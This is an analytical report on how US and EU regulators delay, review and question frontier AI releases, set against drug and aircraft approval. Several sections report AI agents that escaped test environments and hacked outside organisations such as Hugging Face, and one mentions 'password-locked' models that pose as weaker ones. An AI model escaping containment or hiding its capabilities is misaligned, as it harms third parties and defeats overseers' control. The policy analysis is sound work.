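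The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government caused most of that wait, though OpenAI might have staggered the launch a little anyway. Officials had already had a month of previews, and they asked for more time partly because their own procedure was not ready.

#### Did OpenAI have permission?

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

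A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", GovConWire reports. Both statements can be accurate, because Fable 5 was under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light. According to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6 before its release. According to Kessler, Commerce had not needed such agreement between agencies to remove access to Fable 5.

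### Why OpenAI went along

Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models offline with one letter, and Fable 5 was still offline when Altman told his staff about the request. Tom's Hardware reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without prior approval. The threat of export controls would probably have been clear to Altman even if Lutnick didn't mention them.

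The main evidence against this explanation is that, according to a source who spoke to Axios, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. But that earlier work consisted of meetings and previews. Fear of an export control letter could well explain why OpenAI accepted much tighter limits than it had expected, even though it cannot explain why the company first showed officials the model.

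OpenAI also had other business with the government to protect. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. German (2026) writes that the Pentagon then barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic sued. Altman was meanwhile discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. All this gave him good reason to avoid a quarrel with the government and may have influenced him, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The reports of his talks with Lutnick do not mention contracts or the stake as a condition.

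OpenAI probably agreed that some caution was sensible, but not that 20 customers was the right number. It wrote in its launch post that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might misuse a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. Anthropic had staged the release of an earlier Mythos model in April without any such request. But OpenAI judged that its flagship fell short of its own "critical" level for hacking. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also complained in the launch post that the restrictions kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems.

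The timing was commercially bad for OpenAI. A full launch on 26 June would have given it several days on the market while Fable 5 was unavailable. By 9 July Fable 5 was back, and both Meta and SpaceXAI had released updated models that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The request was tolerable because it looked brief. Altman told staff he hoped to release the model more widely a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI publicly called its compliance the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which implies that the alternative was a longer wait.

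The threat and the short delay together explain OpenAI's behaviour better than either does alone. If the government had asked for a six-month delay, the company would have had far more reason to test whether Commerce could do to OpenAI what it had done to Anthropic.

### Secret criteria

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some government role but wanted known rules. OpenAI wrote that customer-by-customer access should not become "the long-term default" and asked for a repeatable process. Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

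On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not describe it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. An official replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

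Some of the framework's contents leaked. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies run the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

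The government also told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the review more accurate, since officials test what the public will get, but also more expensive for the company. A developer can keep working while officials examine an early version, but it loses sales while a finished model sits in a secure facility for 30 days.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. American developers of open models could benefit from the lighter treatment, or they could lose customers who prefer a model the government has tested. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

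Critics across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

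In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticised the NSA director's power both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper proposed that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The outside checks would lengthen the review, but the paper considered this manageable because the centres already have staff and secure buildings.

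There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, because a published test could show hostile governments what American officials can and cannot detect, and developers could train their models to pass it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. He has the better argument, because neither the company nor outside observers can tell a justified question from a pretext without knowing what the reviewers are supposed to decide. EMA publishes its reviewers' concerns when a company withdraws a medicine in Europe, but the public may never hear of it if an AI developer quietly drops or changes a model after a US review. According to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026), the White House had also told CAISI in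 June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

### September's releases

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Twelve days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, this time, as far as is publicly known, without a preview limited to government-approved customers. A review may still have delayed these models, because if a company submits a finished model 30 days before it announces anything, outsiders see an ordinary launch.

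The government did make one request. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, explaining that "they're American companies". The institute usually tests new models before their release, and it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The companies still launched on 22 September, so the request delayed the British testers rather than the releases. The testers apparently had no access to the models before the public did.

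## The EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

US officials reviewed new models under a voluntary framework that they kept secret. The European Union's AI Act is a published law, and since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to fine AI developers that do not answer its questions. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU, and they can keep selling it while questions about it are open.

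The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In October 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In early December it was still assessing the replies.

### What the Commission can do

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Commission usually calls the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the developer's main duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Four articles of the Act give the Commission its powers to enforce these duties.

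| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to check whether the developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | Information from Article 91 requests is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request changes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
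| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office may talk to the company informally first.

An information request can also be a step toward evaluating a developer's model. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance only after finding that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can skip this step if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code.

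Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, though a recall is much harsher. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

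The Act calls all these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores an information request or sends an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a request went unanswered, the Commission would send a second one before it could impose a fine.

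Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year worldwide, €4 billion of it in the EU. The highest possible fine is €600 million, or about 55 days of its EU revenue. Recalling all its models for two months would cost it slightly more, but recalling one model would cost less, because many customers could switch to an older one.

Commission officials have begun to mention recalls in public. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

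### Why a request stops no clock

An AI developer that takes three months to answer the AI Office loses no sales, whereas a company that takes that long to answer a list of questions from the European Medicines Agency loses three months of sales. The Commission has no deadline for deciding anything about the AI model, so it has no review clock to stop. The only deadline in an Article 91 request is the developer's deadline for replying.

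A developer that is already selling its model may prefer to answer slowly, because it may have replaced the model by the time the AI Office has read the answers. Only the threat of a fine or a stronger measure gives the developer a reason to hurry. An open inquiry can also worry investors and business customers, as a long US securities investigation can.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, seems to want developers to take more time before release. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October she urged them to release their newest models only after successful safety tests.

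### What developers send under the Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in 2025 that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

The table lists the main documents that the developer of a model with systemic risk sends to the AI Office. The Act requires the notice in the first row, and the code sets the other deadlines.

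| Document | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Notice that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or will | Two weeks after the developer knows this |
| Framework describing how the company manages risk in general | Five business days after the company confirms it |
| Report on the particular model and its risks | The day of release |
| First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the company learns that its model was involved |

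The model report is the closest equivalent to a drug company's application. It describes the developer's tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. But the AI Office may not receive it until the day the model goes on sale.

A developer can extend even that deadline by sending a short interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, provided the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The extension's stated purpose in the code is to make releases easier. Signatories promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they decide what is unacceptable themselves, using criteria from their own frameworks.

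A late or poor report therefore does not delay a launch. It may prompt an information request or an evaluation while customers are already using the model, and the company will find it harder to claim later that it followed the code.

The AI Office hears about a model before its release, since the notice in the first row can arrive while the developer is still training it. The European Commission also says it held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers in the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission could ask a developer to wait during these talks, as Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to, but the AI Act gives it no power to make a developer postpone a release until the Commission has finished its questions.

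### Two rounds of requests

News reports differ on when the AI Office sent its requests and who received them. The Commission's statements show that it sent some in August and others in October.

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models, unnamed | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
| Late August | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright |
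| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Models that escaped from tests |

Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. It asked developers how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients worldwide. Euractiv gives that number for the copyright requests alone, so fewer companies may have received the safety questions.

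Virkkunen also said some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, because under the AI Act a developer that talks to the AI Office voluntarily may avoid a formal request and loses no sales by talking. Meta's long wait in Ireland gave companies no such reason.

She did not say which companies had received the August requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one.

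The October requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. German media reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The same day, Virkkunen discussed the loss of control over AI models with the Scientific Panel.

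The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which models had escaped, and that the panel had contributed questions since 9 October. The AI Office asked about every such incident, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. The Commission does not say which day it sent the requests, and it may have added the panel's questions to requests it had already begun.

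Some of the confusion comes from a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October. She said the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These were the subjects of the August requests, and she named no companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared the same day. Later articles, such as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), used her words to describe the requests about the incidents.

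### From voluntary documents to a possible investigation

Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests. The Commission's November account does not mention this judgment, so the claim rests on the Euronews report.

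If the report is right, the AI Office had a legal reason to ask again, besides wanting better answers. A company faces a fine under Article 101(1)(b) for an incomplete answer to an Article 91 request, but not for a gap in documents that nobody formally requested. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents that a company volunteered probably do not count as such information.

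The questions look reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic know more than anyone else about what their models did, although listing every escape may take a long search through old test records. The AI Office had asked about general practices in August, and it had an obvious reason to ask about particular incidents as well in October. Neither company was waiting for permission to sell anything, so the requests could not be a de facto refusal.

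The process has been slow by the standards of the industry. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. The AI Office could not use its powers until 2 August, and it sent formal questions about the incidents about two months later. Lack of staff may be part of the reason. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Those safety staff have to follow every advanced model sold in the EU.

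On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Opening an investigation would not take a model off the market either, because the Commission would still have to use Article 93 to do that. More likely, the companies would offer commitments on how they contain their models during tests, and the Commission would make these binding. The companies could negotiate without losing sales, which Anthropic could not do in its talks with the US Commerce Department.

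### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, and a developer has not supplied a model to anyone when the model breaks out of a test and hacks a website.

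A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, which Punto Informatico quotes in Italian. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This reading is sensible as policy, since the exemption presumably exists because a contained test harms nobody outside the laboratory. It has less support in the text, where the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, not on whether the model has affected the market. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but a test in which an agent accidentally escapes and attacks real websites fits that exception poorly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its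 intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development" of these models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty covered only what happens after release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have been making a similar argument when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

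The companies could answer that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, and that an unreleased research model does not. Much then depends on which models escaped, and whether and when they went on the market. If a model was already on the market during the test, the exemption for testing before release does not apply. If the developer released it later, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether the released model's risk assessment took the escape into account. If the developer never released it, the lawyers who doubt the Commission's power have the stronger case.

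No court has decided the question. One might if the Commission fines a company and the company appeals, but that could take years. Despite the dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the AI Office's requests. This does not necessarily mean that they accept the Commission's reading, because a company may send documents simply to avoid the risk of a fine.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has the least power over a model before its release, when questions would give it the most leverage. Even if the Commission is right, it can investigate an escape and punish the developer, but it cannot require the developer to get its approval before release.

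### Releases in Europe while the questions were open

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic delayed, changed or withheld a model in Europe because of the questions. The Commission mentions no such case in its November account. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

The two companies launched new models on 22 September, about four weeks after the August requests. These launches are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Office's questions. Neither company had confirmed receiving an August request, the Office had not yet sent its October requests, and a launch announced in the United States does not always include Europe on the same day.

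The Act already makes clear that a request does not block a release. Even if both companies released everything in Europe on time, the questions could still have had an effect. The AI Office asked what the companies had changed in their safety practices, and a company can tighten its tests or write a more careful risk assessment without postponing a launch.

A late European launch would be just as hard to interpret. The company might have been waiting for US officials to finish their tests, settling a data protection question in Ireland, or short of computing power. The companies' replies to the AI Office might show what they changed and why, but the Act requires the Commission to keep any trade secrets in them confidential.

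## When delay gives a regulator power over an AI release

The AI Office's questions cost OpenAI and Anthropic no sales, whereas the US Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's best models off the market within hours. A simple formula helps to explain why companies respond so differently to regulators. A company that a regulator has asked to change a product will probably agree if

p × T × v > C

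where p is the chance that the regulator can and will hold up the release if the company refuses, T is the number of days of delay the company expects to avoid by agreeing, v is the profit it loses on each of those days, and C is the cost of doing what the regulator asks.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | p | T, days | v, per day | p × T × v | C | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
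| AI model, clear legal power to hold it | 0.9 | 30 | $10m | $270m | $40m | Agrees |
| AI model, doubtful legal power | 0.2 | 30 | $10m | $60m | $40m | Agrees |
| AI model, voluntary review | 0.02 | 30 | $10m | $6m | $40m | Refuses |
| Drug, 30-day hold | 1 | 30 | $2m | $60m | $100m | Refuses |
| Drug, two-year hold | 1 | 730 | $2m | $1,460m | $100m | Agrees |

A regulator with doubtful powers can still get a company to comply. The AI company would refuse only if it put p, the chance that the threatened delay would happen, below about 13%. In a voluntary review p may be close to zero, and then threatening even a long delay would have almost no effect. The drug company would rather lose 30 days of sales than pay for a $100 million trial. Drug regulators get such trials because they can make a company wait for years.

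A 30-day delay matters more to an AI company than to a drug company because AI products become outdated faster. If a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for 120 days, a 30-day hold uses up a quarter of that lead. A drug with 12 years of exclusive sales would lose 0.7% of that period to the same hold. It may lose none if the 12 years start at approval, since the delay then only postpones the sales.

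Each day of a hold, the company loses less than the new model's whole profit, because it can go on selling its older models. It may also lack the computers to serve more customers, in which case it loses less than its prices suggest. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because heavy use of its GPT-6 Astra model had strained its computing capacity.

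A hold can harm a company even if it is unlawful. Commerce had a doubtful legal case against Anthropic, but it lifted its controls before any court ruled on them, and a company that wins in court after six months can't recover the time it lost. When products age this quickly, p depends less on the law than on whether officials are willing to act. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 just after it had seen officials act against Anthropic.

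T includes only the delay that a company can avoid by agreeing. For Pioneer's maize 1507, T was about zero, so the European Commission had almost no leverage even though p was 1.

### A new model every few weeks

If a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and each review takes 180 days, it will eventually have 180 ÷ 60 = 3 models under review at once.

| Day | Event | Under review afterwards |
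| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Model A arrives | A |
| 60 | Model B arrives | A, B |
| 120 | Model C arrives | A, B, C |
| 180 | Regulator approves A; model D arrives | B, C, D |
| 240 | Regulator approves B; model E arrives | C, D, E |

By the day model A goes on sale, the developer has already finished three newer models. If the developer was 120 days ahead of a rival that faces no review, the models it sells are now 60 days behind the rival's.

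The regulator also needs three review teams to keep up. With only one team, it would finish two reviews in the first 360 days while six models arrived. The developer would probably respond by submitting only every third model, so the review would cut its releases from six a year to two. The developer might also withdraw A and B once C was ready, after the regulator had spent months reviewing them.

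The actual intervals between releases in 2026 were not far from 60 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 came out 105 days apart. OpenAI's public launches of GPT-5.6 and of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were 75 days apart. GPT-6 Astra came out between those two launches, after 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described it as upcoming. OpenAI therefore averaged one launch every five to six weeks.

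At those rates, about five OpenAI launches and two Anthropic launches would be under review at once if each review took 180days. If each took 30 days, there would be about one across both companies. A few launches in one summer are too small a sample to establish a steady rate, but they suggest that the 30 days in President Trump's voluntary framework are manageable and that a review as long as a drug's would be too long to manage.

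### What a few weeks' delay costs

Both companies delayed some of their own work in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much a delay harms them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and covered part of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI still launched Astra by 11 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It launched Sol and Luna two days into that pause.

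Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after similar incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about a third of a 120-day lead.

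Some news reports described the six weeks as a delay to a release, probably because Amodei mentioned a separate pause in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Amodei called these delays costly but gave no figure.

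Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. This is only weak evidence that delay does little financial harm, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also describes rumours over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and these rumours might have moved the price too.

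A regulator's hold would probably hurt a company more than these pauses. A company can pause voluntarily at a convenient time, and pausing training doesn't reduce sales until the next model is due. A hold on a finished model reduces sales immediately, after the company has paid to train it. A voluntary pause can also improve a company's reputation for caution, whereas a government hold suggests that something is wrong with the product.

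Amodei's proposals suggest that much of the harm delay does to a company comes from competition. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Ordinary caution about a new procedure may explain part of the difference, but a company that waits falls behind only if its rivals don't wait too.

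### The case for making companies wait

A regulator may have good reasons to wait. The agency in Carpenter's model waits because it finds approval hard to reverse and is still learning about µ, the rate at which a drug does harm. The harm it observes in trials follows

X(t) = µt + σz(t)

where σ measures how noisy the results are and z(t) is random noise with variance t. Dividing X(t) by t gives an estimate of µ with a standard error of σ/√t. The agency therefore has to wait four times as long to halve its uncertainty.

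Carpenter's argument is weaker for many AI models. Testers can run thousands of tests at once, so they can reduce random error with more computers instead of more days. But a model may behave differently in real use than in tests, and neither more tests nor a longer wait will settle that. The regulator would learn more from a staged release, in which a few partners use the model while officials watch. Approval is also easier to reverse when the model runs on the company's own servers, as Anthropic showed by shutting off Fable 5 on the day it received Commerce's letter. Once a company lets anyone download a model, nobody can recall the copies, and the argument applies in full.

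Carpenter also found that a neutral agency would tend to approve products faster when they come from companies that apply often, because it knows more about those companies. This holds even if their safety record is below average. An AI regulator would probably approve OpenAI's fifth model faster than a newcomer's first, even without favouritism.

The most detailed plan for AI approval modeled on these older industries is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the American system for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a very large model. During the months of training, it would agree with the regulator on the safety requirements and the tests for each. It would then submit results as they came in instead of all at the end. The regulator would ask most of its questions before the developer had anything to sell, so answering them would not delay sales.

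The plan also uses the threat of delay to encourage developers to predict a model's capabilities carefully. If a model turned out much more capable during training than its developer had predicted, the regulator could pause the training. Johnson reports that Amodei, on a similar principle, would rather block a model until its safeguards catch up than limit the computing power for AI research, because a company can shorten the delay by making its model safer.

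*Certified Safe* draws on a paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell about whether an agency like the FDA would suit AI. They point out that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well, because its profits depend on future approvals. AI companies would need new approvals far more often. If refusing a request today added five days to each of a developer's next six reviews, the total delay would equal a single 30-day hold. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing depends less on a constant stream of new approvals, which may help explain why it was willing to mislead its regulator about the 737 MAX.

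Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the comparison between AI and drugs works. Drug reviewers have large samples and well-defined risks, while AI testers mostly have neither. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements for an AI model, and calls this perhaps the most threatening problem for approval before sale. Without such a list, a regulator can't say what evidence would be enough, so it can always delay a release by asking for more.

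### Threats without clear legal authority

No country had such a system when the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so officials relied on an informal request backed by an implied threat. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this way of regulating and argues that threats are most useful when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, as with a new technology. A formal rule made then may take years and still be based on a wrong guess, whereas officials can make a threat in a day and drop it when they learn more. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, which would have been very fast for a rule.

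Wu accepts that threats are much harder to justify in settled industries. He quotes the law professor Lars Noah, who called them an "intractable problem" because "such wide-ranging discretionary power" is hard to control. Noah objects to agencies using one power to extract concessions they have no authority to demand. Anthropic's settlement is a good example, because the company promised officials expanded early access to future models, though no law required it, while export controls kept its best public model offline.

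Brito (2014), in an article about Wu's essay, adds that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review by the rest of the government. He also worries about threats that an agency could not enforce at all. Under the formula these should fail because p is zero, but they can still work if the company doesn't know that. A weak regulator therefore has a reason to be vague about its powers. A company may also give in to avoid provoking a stricter law.

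Wu's argument is persuasive for the first weeks after officials discover a new danger. It is less persuasive for a review they expect to repeat every month or two. Between releases, officials have time to write down what they will ask and what they can do if a company refuses, even if they are uncertain about the next model.

### Ways around a hold

If a hold covers only public release, the company can keep using the model internally. AI developers use their best models to help build the next ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. Because the company keeps this benefit during the hold, the regulator has less leverage. The company can also continue using AI to build AI, which is the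 use that most worries many safety researchers.

A regulator could extend the hold to internal use, but it would then have to detect violations. *Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as one of the hardest problems for AI approval and looks to whistleblowers to help expose it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, an employee told regulators about the hidden software that made cars run cleaner during tests. Outside evaluators working within the company could also help. Anthropic has given several such groups, including METR, access similar to that of employees.

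Including internal use would also make a hold much more burdensome. If a 30-day hold applies only to release, every model reaches the public 30 days late, but the company develops new ones as fast as before. If the company also can't use a model to build the next one until the hold ends, the delays could add up. After six models, it could be as much as 180 days behind where it would have been, though the work it did without the new model would reduce that delay.

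A company can also launch in other countries first, as Google did with Bard, so a hold in one market threatens only the profit from that market. If the European Union supplied a fifth of the $10 million a day in the invented example, a European hold would cost $2 million a day. Commerce avoided this problem because its export controls took Anthropic's models offline worldwide. A developer's home country therefore has an advantage over other regulators.

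Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company could describe a new model as a minor update, or win approval for one version and sell another. *Certified Safe* mentions research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. It proposes that developers repeat a large sample of the safety tests after changing a model. This discourages unnecessary changes but also delays useful repairs.

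A regulator can rely less on names if it chooses which models to review by the computing power used to train them. But such thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that training a model with the abilities expected at the paper's own threshold cost over $150 million in 2024 and would cost about $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to let some capable models through without a review or accept a much longer queue.

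AI can also write answers faster than officials can read them. Suppose five reviewers each read 200 pages a day. In 30 days they can read 30,000 pages, which a developer's AI could produce in hours. A clock stop then gives officials little extra time, because the clock restarts almost as soon as they send their questions. Officials could limit the length of the answers, summarise them with AI, or spend more time testing the model directly. They could also use AI to write more questions, which would be worse for the company, since it loses money while the exchange continues. Some answers will still take time, such as those that require the company to build and test a new safeguard.

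The most serious objection is that a hold helps the company's rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who might all prefer to slow down together, but who each fear losing their place if they slow down alone. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

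This is a good argument against holding only one company's model, but a weaker one against holding every comparable model for the same time. Equal holds don't change which company is ahead. They also cost each company less, because customers have no newer rival model to switch to. A regulator that treats companies equally therefore gives up some of its leverage.

Foreign companies might still gain from a delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 30-day delay would use up 8% to 17% of a lead that size. If delays added up from one model to the next, they could eliminate the lead within a year or two.

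### Rules for a fair clock stop

A regulator with the power to hold up a model's release could misuse it by asking questions until the company gave up, without ever revealing its objection. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on safety standards, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions about companies' own pauses. Regulators' holds should meet the same standard, and three rules from the older industries could help: a limit on clock stops, publication of the questions, and automatic refusal when the company does not answer.

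A limit on clock stops reduces T directly. The European Medicines Agency normally allows two stops, and Australia's offshore regulator allows two requests. But work by Carpenter and colleagues on FDA deadlines suggests that officials who run out of time may approve a product they still doubt. If the company is allowed to launch when the time runs out, it also has a reason to send thin answers and wait.

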